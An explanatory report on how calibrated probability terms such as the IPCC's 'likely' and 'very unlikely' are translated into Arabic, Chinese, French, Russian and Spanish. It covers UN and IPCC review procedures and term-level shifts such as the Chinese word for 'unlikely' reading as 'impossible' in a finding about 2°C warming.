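# Translating probability terms in multilateral findings across the UN languages

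## Probability words with fixed meanings, and what translation can do to them

International organisations that assess evidence for governments are often uncertain about their conclusions, and they usually express that uncertainty in words such as "likely" or "very unlikely". These words have no fixed meaning in ordinary speech. Some organisations therefore publish a table that gives each word a fixed range of probabilities, so that "likely" means a probability of 66% or more wherever their reports use it as a grade. A word with such a range is a *calibrated term*, and the full ordered set of words and ranges is a *likelihood scale*. The best-known scale is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which 195 governments commission assessments of climate science.

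A table of this kind fixes the meaning of words in one language. The UN issues its documents in six official languages, which UN Geneva's *What multilingualism means to us* lists as Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. For each English term, a translator has to find a word that readers of the other language will take to cover the same range, but ordinary dictionaries do not give probabilities.

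Differences in translation matter more when a finding concerns someone's conduct, as in a *breach finding*, which is an international body's formal conclusion on whether a party broke an agreed rule. Suppose the body supervising an agreement on artificial intelligence concludes that a state "very likely" trained a larger AI system than the agreement allows. If that state's officials read a language version where the wording sounds to them like "quite possibly", they and their accusers will be arguing about claims of different strength.

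### Why experts grade findings in words, and why some add numbers

Intelligence work illustrates the case for grading. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for fellow CIA analysts, describes an officer reporting on an aerial photograph. The photograph shows a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The officer infers from the aircraft and buildings that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, and the evidence makes perhaps 90% of the case. The officer also judges that the owners will "probably" improve the runways at some point, a decision they may not yet have made. Without the qualifiers, a reader would take all three statements as equally firm.

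However, qualifiers can fail without anybody noticing. In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, on which Kent sat, issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the questioner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board. The lowest odds they gave were 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20. They had all approved the same sentence, in their own language, after working through the same evidence.

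Kent and a colleague responded with a table of odds. They first assigned a number to each of eleven phrases, but soon judged this a mistake because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and the words could not convey them. Their second table started from the numbers and had five grades between impossibility and certainty. Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the "poets", resisted it. One objected that artificial definitions lend language a bogus precision. Kent conceded the poets' practical point that many readers are poets too, and will miss a technical meaning however carefully the writer has fixed it. He gave up the idea of printing the table in every estimate. A survey of analysts in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* suggests that the worry was sound, since respondents broadly agreed on "probable" and its near equivalents but disagreed a good deal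 about other expressions.

According to the psychologist David Budescu, people overwhelmingly prefer to convey uncertainty in words, because words feel more natural and exact figures can imply a precision that the evidence lacks. But readers differ widely in how they understand the words, and those who overlook this have what Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, calls "an illusion of communication". A likelihood scale is a compromise between words and numbers that keeps the word in the sentence and gives its range in a table elsewhere.

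### The IPCC scale

The IPCC developed its scale in stages. Only the working group on physical science used graded language in the first assessment, and the IPCC first attempted a common standard with the third. The present rules, written after an outside review criticised the differences between the working groups, are in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The IPCC kept them for its sixth assessment, and *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), prepared for an IPCC workshop but not endorsed by the IPCC, still cites the 2010 note as the guide to grading findings. The seventh assessment is under way, with expert review of the first draft on physical science scheduled for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

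The ranges below come from *Climate Change 2021*, the summary for policymakers of the sixth assessment's volume on physical science (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021). Seven terms make up the standard scale, and authors may use the three additional terms where they fit.

| Term | Probability of the outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | standard |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | additional |
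| Very likely | 90–100% | standard |
| Likely | 66–100% | standard |
| More likely than not | >50–100% | additional |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | standard |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | standard |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | standard |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | additional |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | standard |

The ranges overlap. "Likely" covers 66–100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely", "extremely likely" or "virtually certain", and an outcome with a probability of 97% satisfies four of the terms. Readers will usually infer from a plain "likely" that the evidence did not support "very likely", but that inference comes from ordinary conversation, not from the table. Budescu considers the overlap a defect and recommends dividing the scale into separate ranges, with "likely" covering, for example, 60–85%. Overlap can be useful, however, when a rule depends on the grade.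 If an agreement provided for an inspection whenever a breach was "likely", the overlapping ranges would make it clear that a "very likely" breach also qualifies.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also describe the boundaries of the probability ranges as "fuzzy", and their own reasoning relies on this. They infer that if an outcome is "likely" (66% or more), every alternative is "unlikely" (33% or less), although a 66% probability leaves 34% for the alternatives. They prefer that authors who know enough give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, instead of a probability word.

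Each organisation sets these meanings for itself. Kent's table put "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points, and Kent accepted "likely" as a synonym. A 95% chance therefore falls outside Kent's "likely" but inside the IPCC's. The two definitions of "virtually certain" meet only at 99%, because Kent treated it as equivalent to "almost certain", or roughly 87–99%, while the IPCC reserves it for 99% and above. Even a translator with perfect English cannot tell from the word alone which range the author intended. The italics in the 2021 summary help by marking where "likely" carries the IPCC's range.

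The percentages attached to these terms can be understood differently because statisticians use the word "probability" in at least two ways. In classical statistics, a 90% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated uses. In Bayesian statistics, the 90% is a degree of belief, which starts from an initial assumption and changes with the evidence. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that the IPCC draws on both, sometimes for the same quantity. For human-caused warming by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave 0.89–1.17°C and a classical one 0.92–1.30°C. The IPCC took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered these and a third study, and called that range, 0.8–1.3°C, "likely". On Dethier's reading, the term conveys only how well a claim fits the evidence, as measured by the best available method.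 This makes the translator's task slightly easier, since the translated word has to convey a probability range but no particular theory of probability.

Scientists propose the grades, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line and can contest them. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes the arguments over wording at the 2021 approval meeting. Germany asked why it was only "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The scientists answered that natural variability could mask the difference for a time. Saudi Arabia opposed calling a cause of warming "dominant" because the word was not calibrated, and preferred "main". According to the meeting record quoted in the chapter, its delegate added that "more than 50%" corresponds to "likely", but on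 the IPCC's scale it corresponds to "more likely than not". The final summary defines a "main driver" as one responsible for more than half of a change, which is a share and not a probability. If delegates can make such mistakes while settling the text, a translator who has only the text could easily repeat them.

### Likelihood is not confidence

Alongside its likelihood scale, the IPCC uses a *confidence level* (very low, low, medium, high or very high) to rate the strength of the evidence for a finding and how far experts agree about it. Authors first judge the evidence to be limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then judge the agreement to be low, medium or high. Confidence increases with stronger evidence or greater agreement, but no formula sets the level, and two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same combination. Mastrandrea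 and colleagues state explicitly that readers should not interpret a confidence level as a probability.

The 2021 summary has examples of each. It uses the likelihood term "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, for the finding that human influence contributed to the pattern of rainfall changes since the middle of the twentieth century. It uses "high confidence", a confidence level with no corresponding percentage, for the finding that oxygen levels have fallen in many upper regions of the ocean over the same period.

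A likelihood and a confidence level can also appear in one sentence. Dethier quotes the IPCC's 2013 report on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The report gives it as "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C with high confidence, and "very unlikely" above 6°C with medium confidence. The second statement means that the chance of warming above 6°C is at most 10%, and that the grounds for that figure are only moderately good. Where a finding has a likelihood but no confidence level, the reader should assume that confidence is high or very high.

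The distinction between even odds and a lack of knowledge would matter a great deal in a breach finding. If inspectors examined everything they asked for and found that the evidence fit an innocent explanation and a guilty one equally well, they could state with high confidence that a breach is "about as likely as not". If the state refused them entry, they would not know. In everyday language, "perhaps" covers both cases. The 2010 note forbids using "about as likely as not" for a lack of knowledge, and Kent, for a similar purpose, reserved the bare word "possible" for events to which an analyst could assign no odds.

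Confidence and likelihood are hard to keep separate even in English. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes the criticism that the differences between the IPCC's scales remain unclear. The risk in translation is that "high confidence" becomes something like "high probability", which gives readers a number that was not in the original.

### Three faults that can change a finding

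A graded finding can go wrong between languages in three ways, and each calls for a different kind of check.

A translator may choose the wrong word. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) point out in *Lost in translation* that in the Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report, "unlikely" was translated with a term that literally means "impossible". A bilingual reader can catch such an error by comparing the two texts, and a corrected edition can remove it.

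Readers may understand a correctly translated term differently from what was intended. In the same experiments, Chinese readers gave the Chinese term for "likely" a median probability of 50%, well below the scale's minimum of 66%, even though Harris and colleagues did not fault the translation. Finding this difference requires asking readers for numbers, because the words match in any dictionary and comparing the texts will not reveal it.

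Finally, two language versions may differ when no rule settles which one counts. If the English text of a breach finding used "very likely" and the Russian text a word closer to "probably", the accuser could rely on one and the accused on the other. Better translation makes such conflicts rarer, but resolving one requires a legal rule. UN Geneva has such a rule for recordings of its meetings, under which only the speech in its original language, not the interpretation, is an authentic record. A written finding issued in six languages also needs a rule, and the parties will find it easier to agree on one before they know whom it favours.

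## How UN and IPCC texts are translated from English into the other official languages

Authors write the IPCC's graded findings in English, and governments approve them in that language. Translators at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that hosts the IPCC's secretariat, then produce the Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions. Hundreds of people may examine the English word for a grade before it is published, but far fewer examine its translations, and the IPCC has relied on volunteers to do so.

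### Drafting and approval in English

The IPCC's written procedures (2013) direct authors to use calibrated language. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and governments and experts review the second for at least eight weeks. Governments then send final written comments on the summary for policymakers, and their delegates in the responsible working group approve it line by line. The delegates only "accept" the much longer chapters, meaning they consider them comprehensive and balanced but have not gone through each sentence.

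Robert Vautard, a meteorologist who helped write the IPCC's 2021 report, recalled in a radio interview that the authors sometimes spent hours or days on a definition so that colleagues with different first languages would understand it the same way (cited in Nerlich, 2021, *IPCC reports, climate change and language work*). At the approval session, each sentence of the summary appears on a large screen. Officials propose changes, the authors decide whether the full report supports them, and the chair brings down a gavel when the participants agree.

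This gives a calibrated term some protection, because people from many countries have tested whether they understand the English wording. But their agreement does not establish that Russian or Arabic has a word that readers will take to cover the same range of probabilities.

Interpreters help delegates follow the debate, but they do not produce a second text for approval. Their choices can also change how cautious a speaker sounds. Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Hedges in Bidirectional Translations of Publicity-Oriented Documents*, summarise two earlier studies of hedges, the words that soften a claim or limit its scope. One found that female interpreters at the European Parliament used significantly more hedges than male interpreters. The other found fewer hedges in interpreted Chinese press briefings than in spontaneous English speeches, although that difference may come from the speakers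 rather than the interpreters. A delegate could therefore agree to an English "likely" after hearing a somewhat stronger or weaker word, and the written translation may use a different word from the one the delegate heard.

Many governments do not attend IPCC sessions and so depend entirely on the written text. According to a progress report from the IPCC secretariat (2026), delegates from 90 of the 195 member countries attended the October 2025 session in Lima, where they agreed on the outline of a methodology report. Attendance may be higher when a major summary is up for approval.

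A further difficulty is that the official translations are made after the English text is approved. Once a working group has approved its summary, the Panel, the IPCC's full membership meeting in session, cannot change it. If a translator then finds that two grades are hard to tell apart in Arabic, or that an English phrase has two possible meanings, it is too late to ask the delegates for a different phrase.

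### Who checks the translations

The sections of the IPCC procedures on preparing, reviewing and approving reports do not mention translation. Authors must use calibrated terms, but those sections make no one responsible for ensuring that the terms keep their meaning in the other five languages.

Some members of the Bureau, the elected group that leads the IPCC's scientific work, have checked the translations, a role that the IPCC's *Informal Group on Publications* (2022) describes as ad hoc and voluntary. The Informal Group recommended a more formal process in September 2022, with consistency between the approved English and its translations as a key principle.

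Under the proposal, the authors help add new terms to an online glossary while they are still writing. All the working groups share the glossary, which links each English term to its equivalents in the other UN languages. WMO translators use it to prepare a first draft. A contracted reviewer, called a Science Editor, then checks the draft and consults the authors where necessary, while interested governments organise their own review. For each language, a Bureau member convenes an editorial sub-committee, which settles the remaining disagreements by consensus. Its members include the translators, the Science Editors and government representatives.

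The shared glossary is the most promising part for calibrated terms. If it contained an agreed equivalent for each grade, the three working groups' different translators would at least use the same word for "very likely". The Science Editor would also be well placed to catch a plain error such as the Chinese "impossible" for "unlikely" in the 2007 report. But the group's outline does not mention the likelihood scale, so systematic checks of the grades would depend on how the editors and sub-committees understood their task.

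Each sub-committee would also compare its own language with English, but the outline includes no step for comparing the five translations with one another. The sub-committees might approve an Arabic term slightly stronger than the English and a Russian term slightly weaker, even though the two differ more than either sub-committee would allow between its own term and the English.

When governments take part in translation, officials who use the translated texts in their work can spot phrases that sound odd or misleading, but they can also use a translation dispute to reopen an argument they lost over the English. This risk is modest in climate science, since few findings concern a particular state. But if a body that issues breach findings copied the arrangement, the accused state could help decide how strong the accusation sounded in its own language.

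The IPCC has been slow to put the proposal into effect. *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (IPCC, 2024) records that in January 2024 the Panel created a budget line for Science Editors and asked the Bureau to draft terms of reference for a publications committee. The resulting draft (IPCC, 2024) proposed nine members, chosen partly so that they would collectively know the UN languages. They would ensure that the language sub-committees were set up in time, propose ways to improve the quality and review of translations, and prepare a guide to best practice. The draft does not mention calibrated terms either.

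The Panel agreed terms of reference later in 2024. In March 2026, three and a half years after the original recommendation, the IPCC secretariat reported that it had opened discussions on starting the committee's work and that the working groups had been invited to nominate members. The IPCC is also supposed to review its written procedures every five years, but that same month the Panel postponed the review to future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026).

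### Fifteen months for the 2021 summary

The IPCC released the English summary of its physical science report on 9 August 2021 and announced the Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions fifteen months later, on 16 November 2022. The press release announcing the translations gives no year, but it must be from 2022 because it mentions a report published in April 2022 and another still planned for March 2023. The 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow took place before the translations were announced.

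The timing also suggests that this summary went through the older, voluntary form of checking, because the informal group had agreed on a new form only seven weeks before the translations appeared.

Translations of other parts of the Sixth Assessment Report took longer or had not appeared by July 2026. The table shows their status that month, as listed on the IPCC's translation page for the physical science volume and its *Translations* page for the volume on impacts and adaptation.

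| Part of the Sixth Assessment Report | Available in | Marked "coming soon" in |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science: summary for policymakers | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish | none |
| Physical science: technical summary, frequently asked questions and glossary | Chinese, French | Arabic, Russian, Spanish |
| Physical science: headline statements | none | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish |
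| Impacts and adaptation: summary for policymakers and all other listed parts | none | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish |

The two pages may be out of date, and a finished translation could exist elsewhere. However, according to the IPCC progress report, the Panel told the secretariat in October 2025 to concentrate its remaining money for scientific editing in the sixth assessment on the summaries for policymakers and the glossaries. Those parts were therefore probably still unfinished.

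The translated 2021 summary gives readers the most prominent findings, but anyone who wants to trace a grade back to the evidence will soon need English, because the lists of planned translations include summaries and supporting material but not the chapters. The lack of published Arabic, Russian and Spanish glossaries from this report affects future translators more than readers.

Funding is part of the problem, because translation shares a trust fund with other work and the fund depends heavily on voluntary contributions. In January 2024 the Panel noted "with concern" that these contributions had declined. At the same session, according to the IPCC decisions, it asked for estimates of the cost of translating the technical summaries, frequently asked questions and glossaries.

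The Panel has asked the secretariat to finish the scientific editing and translation of future reports within one year of their completion. The 2021 summary would have missed that deadline by about three months. A special report on cities, which the Panel expects in early 2027, should be an early test of the deadline.

By July 2026, the summary on impacts and adaptation was available in German, Swedish and Polish, which are not official UN languages, while the page linking to those versions still listed all five UN translations as forthcoming. Governments or institutions in the countries concerned produce the non-UN versions. The IPCC welcomes and links to them but accepts no responsibility for their accuracy. A German official therefore has no assurance from the IPCC that the German word for "likely" denotes the same probability range as the English term.

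### Terminology, revision and corrections at the UN

Translators elsewhere in the UN can look up established equivalents in UNTERM, the organisation's public terminology database, which covers the six official languages. More senior translators, called revisers, check many drafts against the original.

Both aids work best for terms such as the name of a treaty body, where an equivalent is plainly right or wrong. A database entry can make translators use the same word for "likely" every time, which would prevent some confusion. But readers may still take that word to mean a different range of probabilities than intended, and a reviser cannot detect this problem by comparing the texts.

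When an error gets past the reviser, the organisation may issue a *corrigendum*, a published notice that formally corrects an earlier document. The European Commission uses corrigenda to monitor quality after publication, as part of a measure called the correction rate. Biel and Pytel (2021), in *Corrigenda of EU Legislative Acts as an Indicator of Quality Assurance Failures*, also use corrigenda to assess quality, studying the kinds of error they correct in the Polish versions of EU laws.

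*Facing Translation Errors at International Organizations* (Prieto Ramos, 2020) examines corrigenda from the EU's law-making institutions, the UN and the World Trade Organization in 2005, 2010 and 2015, and draws on consultations with people inside the institutions. The number of corrigenda to EU legal acts was growing. Prieto Ramos found that the UN also corrects translations through a "reissue for technical reasons", in which it publishes the document again.

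A corrigendum identifies the words that have changed. A reissued document gives the correct wording, but readers may have to compare it with an old copy to find out what was wrong. This matters to anyone who has already relied on the faulty text. If the Spanish version of a breach finding first used too strong a term and newspapers quoted it, replacing the document without notice would leave the accused state with little evidence to support a request for a retraction.

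Reissues also make corrigenda a poor basis for comparing institutions, since a low count at the UN may reflect how it makes corrections rather than better translation. Any count of corrections also leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. Readers are likely to complain about a mistranslated date or a missing "not", but a probability word that is slightly too weak still reads well, so it may stay in the text for years.

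The IPCC has an error protocol under which people can report suspected mistakes in its assessment, synthesis, special and methodology reports. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the IPCC secretariat registered four claims. Three went to the task force on greenhouse gas inventories. The fourth concerned the synthesis report of the sixth assessment and went to the chair and the executive committee. The protocol's title does not mention translations, and a reader who suspects an error in one would have to work out whether the protocol applies.

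### How often translators keep a hedge

Corrections reveal only the mistakes that an institution has acknowledged, so comparing whole documents with their translations gives a better idea of how often translators keep a hedge. Jiang and Zhang aligned the UN Secretary-General's annual reports from 2018 to 2022 sentence by sentence with the Chinese versions. The translators kept 324 of the 331 hedges in the English reports, or about 98%, omitted the other seven, and added none.

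For comparison, Jiang and Zhang also examined the Chinese government's annual work reports and their official English translations, from 2000 to 2004 and from 2018 to 2022. The translators retained 83–85% of the hedges, added 60 across the two periods and modified 51. In the 2003 report, for instance, they inserted "some" before "departments and trades" in the phrase "unhealthy tendencies in the departments and trades". The UN translators stayed much closer to their source, which is encouraging for an organisation that wants its grades preserved in translation.

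One of the seven omissions involves a warning in the 2018 UN report that violence linked to organised crime "can derail" efforts towards peace. Jiang and Zhang translate the Chinese version back into English as "will derail", which makes the possibility a certainty. They believe the translator did this deliberately, to stress the danger and signal China's agreement with the UN. However, comparing the texts cannot establish a motive. The Chinese verb, *huì*, can also describe what tends to happen, so the translator may have thought it a natural equivalent for "can".

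The 98% figure is limited evidence that translators retain calibrated terms. The study's list of hedges includes "some", "about", "may" and "according to", but not "likely" or "unlikely". Many of the listed expressions have little to do with probability. In the more recent English translations of the Chinese government reports, 285 of the 437 hedges were phrases such as "in accordance with" and "law-based". Most of these are easy to translate, so a high retention rate is unsurprising.

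The study also supports a wider claim that English political texts hedge more than Chinese ones, but the evidence is mixed. The English versions of the government reports contain more hedges in total, but the Chinese originals contain more per thousand words by Jiang and Zhang's word count (6.9 against 4.6 in the later period). Because the two languages divide text into words differently, neither comparison settles whether English hedges more. It would be premature to conclude that translators into Chinese will tend to make "likely" sound more certain.

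A count of this kind records whether a hedge is present, not whether it has kept its strength. If a Chinese translation replaced "very likely" with a phrase meaning "possibly", the sentence would still contain a hedge. The translators of China's 2018 government report made a comparable change when they rendered a commitment of "more than 30 billion yuan" as "around 30 billion yuan" in English, which turned a minimum into an approximation. "Likely" on the IPCC's scale is also a minimum, 66% or more, and a translation that suggested "around 66%" would leave out the higher probabilities that the term covers.

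## The IPCC scale in the six UN languages, word by word

Comparing the calibrated terms one by one can show where a translation has changed their meaning. The IPCC's 2021 summary on physical science gives its likelihood scale in a footnote near the beginning, and every official translation repeats it. The translations, which all list Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) as authors, are titled *تغير المناخ 2021* in Arabic, *气候变化2021* in Chinese, *Changement climatique 2021* in French, *Изменение климата, 2021 год* in Russian and *Cambio climático 2021* in Spanish.

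The table gives each term with a gloss, kept literal to show the term's parts. Many of the terms would sound more natural to a native speaker than they look here.

| Range | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | virtually certain | مؤكدة تقريباً "almost certain" | 几乎确定 "almost certain" | quasi-certain "almost certain" | практически достоверно "practically certain" | prácticamente seguro "practically certain" |
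| 95–100% | extremely likely | مرجحة للغاية "extremely likely" | 极可能 "extremely possible" | extrêmement probable "extremely probable" | крайне вероятно "extremely probable" | sumamente probable "supremely probable" |
| 90–100% | very likely | مرجحة إلى حد كبير "likely to a great extent" | 很可能 "very possible" | très probable "very probable" | весьма вероятно "very probable" | muy probable "very probable" |
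| 66–100% | likely | مرجحة "likely" | 可能 "possible" | probable "probable" | вероятно "probable" | probable "probable" |
| >50–100% | more likely than not | تزيد أرجحية حدوثها عن عدمه "its likelihood of happening exceeds that of not happening" | 多半可能 "more-than-half possible" | plus probable qu'improbable "more probable than improbable" | скорее вероятно, чем нет "sooner probable than not" | más probable que improbable "more probable than improbable" |
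| 33–66% | about as likely as not | تقارب أرجحية حدوثها أرجحية عدمه "its likelihood of happening is close to that of not happening" | 或许可能 "perhaps possible" | à peu près aussi probable qu'improbable "about as probable as improbable" | почти так же вероятно, как и нет "almost as probable as not" | tan probable como improbable "as probable as improbable" |
| 0–33% | unlikely | غير مرجحة "not likely" | 不可能 "not possible" | improbable "improbable" | маловероятно "little-probable" | improbable "improbable" |
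| 0–10% | very unlikely | غير مرجحة إلى حد كبير "not likely to a great extent" | 很不可能 "very not-possible" | très improbable "very improbable" | очень маловероятно "very little-probable" | muy improbable "very improbable" |
| 0–5% | extremely unlikely | غير مرجحة للغاية "not likely, extremely" | 极不可能 "extremely not-possible" | extrêmement improbable "extremely improbable" | крайне маловероятно "extremely little-probable" | sumamente improbable "supremely improbable" |
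| 0–1% | exceptionally unlikely | غير مرجحة بشكل استثنائي "not likely, exceptionally" | 几乎不可能 "almost not possible" | extraordinairement improbable "extraordinarily improbable" | крайне маловероятно "extremely little-probable" | extraordinariamente improbable "extraordinarily improbable" |

The probability ranges are the same in all six languages except for a misprint in the Russian footnote, which gives "66–00 %" for "likely". Most readers will understand this as "66–100 %".

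### How each language forms its steps

Every term in the English scale except the highest, "virtually certain", is based on the adjective "likely". The adverbs "very" and "extremely" strengthen it. The prefix "un-" reverses its meaning for the lower half of the scale, where the same adverbs indicate probabilities closer to zero. The two middle terms, "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not", compare the probability of an event with that of its opposite.

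French and Spanish can copy this almost piece by piece, with *probable* and *improbable*. The one visible loss is in the middle of the Spanish scale, where *tan probable como improbable* omits "about". Without the footnote, the phrase suggests exactly 50%, although the range is 33% to 66%. The Russian term for the same grade begins with *pochti* ("almost"), which suggests slightly less than 50%.

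For the lower half of the scale, Russian uses *maloveroyatno*, a single word made from "little" and "probable", which expresses low probability without a "not". Russian also translates "very" in two ways, using *ves'ma* in "very likely" and *ochen'* in "very unlikely". Both adverbs mean "very", so the change does little harm, though a careful reader might wonder whether the translator intended a difference.

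The Arabic adjective *murajjaha* comes from a verb for the heavier side of a pair of scales. It therefore implies that the evidence tips towards the event, which suits "likely" well, and its negation implies that the evidence does not. But Arabic puts the phrase of degree after the adjective, which makes the term for "very unlikely" ambiguous. It can mean "unlikely, to a great extent", as intended, or "not likely to a great extent". The second reading only rules out "very likely", so a probability of 80% would fit it. Most readers will probably choose the intended sense, and the Arabic footnote helps because it states after each term that it "means" a probability between two figures.

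Word order prevents that ambiguity in Chinese. The adverb comes first, then the negation *bù*, then *kěnéng*, so in 很不可能 "very" can only modify "not possible". Chinese also marks the two ends of the scale more clearly than English does, using the same adverb, *jīhū* ("almost"), in "almost certain" and "almost impossible", but the word *kěnéng* itself is a problem.

### Where neighbouring terms run together

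The lowest two grades are hard to tell apart in several languages. In ordinary usage, "exceptionally unlikely" is no closer to zero than "extremely unlikely", and the French and Spanish pairs have the same problem. The Russian footnote uses *krayne maloveroyatno* for both 0–1% and 0–5%, so a reader who meets the phrase in a finding cannot tell which grade is meant, even with the footnote open. A different adverb for the lowest grade would be enough to separate them.

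A second overlap in Russian is between the terms for likelihood and confidence. "Virtually certain" is *prakticheski dostoverno*, and a confidence level is *stepen' dostovernosti*, from the same root. One paragraph on the ocean describes the warming of the upper ocean since the 1970s as *prakticheski dostoverno* and, two sentences later, reports a "high degree of *dostovernost'*" that oxygen has declined in many regions. A reader could easily take the second phrase, which expresses confidence, for a slightly weaker version of the first, which expresses likelihood. The other four translations use unrelated words for the two ideas.

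Chinese readers may rank two terms in the middle of the scale in the wrong order. *Duōbàn* (多半), in the term for "more likely than not", literally means "more than half" and in conversation often means "most probably". *Kěnéng* (可能) alone often means no more than "possibly". Someone who has not seen the ranges could therefore think 多半可能 (more than 50%) is stronger than 可能 (66% or more). This is an inference from ordinary usage, since Harris and colleagues did not include 多半可能 in their experiments.

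The Arabic text often departs from the footnote's terms, although these comparisons assume that the translated findings follow them. The footnote translates "extremely likely" as *murajjaha lil-ghaya*, but three paragraphs on observed changes use *murajjah jiddan*, which literally means "very likely" and is not on the Arabic scale. A bilingual reader would wrongly match it to the English "very likely", which has a minimum of 90% instead of 95%.

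"Very likely" varies more in the Arabic version. Some paragraphs follow the footnote, but the one on a shift in the southern jet stream uses *min al-muhtamal jiddan*, which comes from another root. For the human contribution to sea-level rise, the Arabic is *'ala al-arjah*, which means "probably" or "most likely" and has no word for "very". The French version of that sentence uses *très probablement*, which matches the French footnote. Since *al-arjah* shares a root with the Arabic term for "likely", an Arabic reader who consulted the footnote would naturally read it as 66–100%. This would lower the finding's minimum probability from 90% to 66%, even though the scale itself is not at fault.

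The French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese versions use different terms for "very likely" and "extremely likely" in those same paragraphs. But a later Chinese heading, about outcomes that scientists cannot rule out, uses 极可能, the term for "extremely likely", where the English refers to warming well above the "very likely" range. The paragraph directly below the heading uses the correct term, 很可能.

### How "unlikely" became "impossible"

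In everyday Chinese, *kěnéng* covers much of what English divides among "possible", "may" and "likely". The Chinese summary uses it to mean "possible" in the title of the part on future climate, 可能的未来气候, and to mean a probability of at least 66% in graded findings. Readers can tell the two uses apart mainly by the italics on the graded terms, which are easily lost when somebody copies a sentence into an email or a news article.

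For probabilities above 50%, a reader who takes *kěnéng* as "possible" will underrate a finding but still understand that it leans towards the event happening. Negation makes the problem worse. English "unlikely" leaves room for an event to happen, but Chinese *bù kěnéng* (不可能) negates "possible" and ordinarily means "impossible". The IPCC scale uses it for 0–33%, so it can describe an event that has almost a one-in-three chance of happening.

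The problem is smaller for the three lower grades. An adverb such as "very" or "extremely" signals that the writer is grading something, so 很不可能 and 极不可能 pass reasonably well as "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely". The scale's weakest negative term therefore sounds like its strongest, because plain "impossible", used for 0–33%, rules out the small chance that "almost impossible", used for 0–1%, leaves open.

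Harris and colleagues tested this with 84 first-year psychology students at Shandong Normal University. The students saw eight Chinese expressions one at a time, in random order, and gave each a number from 0 to 100 that best matched what an expert would mean by using it about a future event. Seven of the expressions came from the IPCC's 2007 report. For 不可能, 51% of the students answered zero, which the researchers took as confirmation that the translation was wrong.

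The experiment shows how students read the word without the IPCC's ranges or a sentence about the climate, both of which readers of a report can have. The answer scale may also have encouraged zeros, because its lower end was labelled "absolutely impossible", which in Chinese would naturally contain 不可能. Nearly half of the students gave a figure above zero, perhaps because they doubted that an expert would rule out a future event entirely. But the case against the translation does not depend on the exact percentage, because a translator who turned 不可能 back into English would almost certainly write "impossible".

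The 2021 Chinese summary, published eight years after the study, still used 不可能 for 0–33%. All seven terms that Harris and colleagues list from the 2007 Chinese report reappear unchanged in 2021. The term stayed even though Zhai Panmao, from China, co-chaired the working group that produced the report. It is unclear whether he or anyone else reviewed the Chinese footnote, so the term may have been kept deliberately or because nobody looked at it again.

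The match between 2007 and 2021 does not show which words the Chinese versions of the fifth assessment (2013–14) and the 2023 synthesis report used here. The 2021 footnote describes its terminology as consistent with the fifth assessment, but the same sentence appears in the other translations and concerns the scale as a whole, so it does not establish which Chinese words the earlier report used.

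### The 2°C finding in Chinese

The mistranslated term appears in a finding about one of the temperature limits in the Paris Agreement. Paragraph B.1.2 of the summary covers whether global warming will exceed 2°C this century under five emissions scenarios. With high or very high emissions, it will. With intermediate emissions, it is "extremely likely" to. In the English version of the next sentence, warming is "extremely unlikely" to exceed 2°C with very low emissions (a scenario called SSP1-1.9) and "unlikely" to with low emissions (SSP1-2.6).

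The Chinese sentence uses 极不可能超过2°C for the first scenario and 不可能超过2°C for the second. According to the footnote, these mean a probability of at most 5% and at most 33%, respectively. Without the footnote, the second phrase means that warming "cannot exceed 2°C". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the low-emission path guarantees the 2°C limit, when the assessed probability of exceeding it is up to 33%.

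In their ordinary sense, the two phrases together mean that warming is extremely unlikely to pass 2°C with very low emissions and cannot pass it with somewhat higher emissions, so the path with more emissions looks safer. An attentive reader may notice that this makes no physical sense and look for a technical definition, but the sentence is grammatical and a hurried reader may miss the problem.

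The table just above the paragraph supports a better reading. It gives the warming expected in each scenario. For SSP1-2.6, the best estimate for 2081–2100 is 1.8°C, with a "very likely" range of 1.3–2.4°C, which covers 90% of the probability. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, there is a 5% chance of warming above 2.4°C and a larger chance of warming above 2°C, which rules out "cannot". For SSP1-1.9, the range for the same period ends at 1.8°C, so warming above 2°C is less likely than under SSP1-2.6, an order that the wording does not preserve.

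The damage is limited in that only this paragraph uses the bare 不可能 as a grade in the summary's parts on the current state of the climate and its possible futures. The other negative findings there include an adverb. For example, land and ocean are "very unlikely" to turn from absorbing carbon to releasing it by 2100 in scenarios without net removal of carbon dioxide, and 很不可能 conveys that adequately.

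### Two ways to say "unlikely" in the same characters

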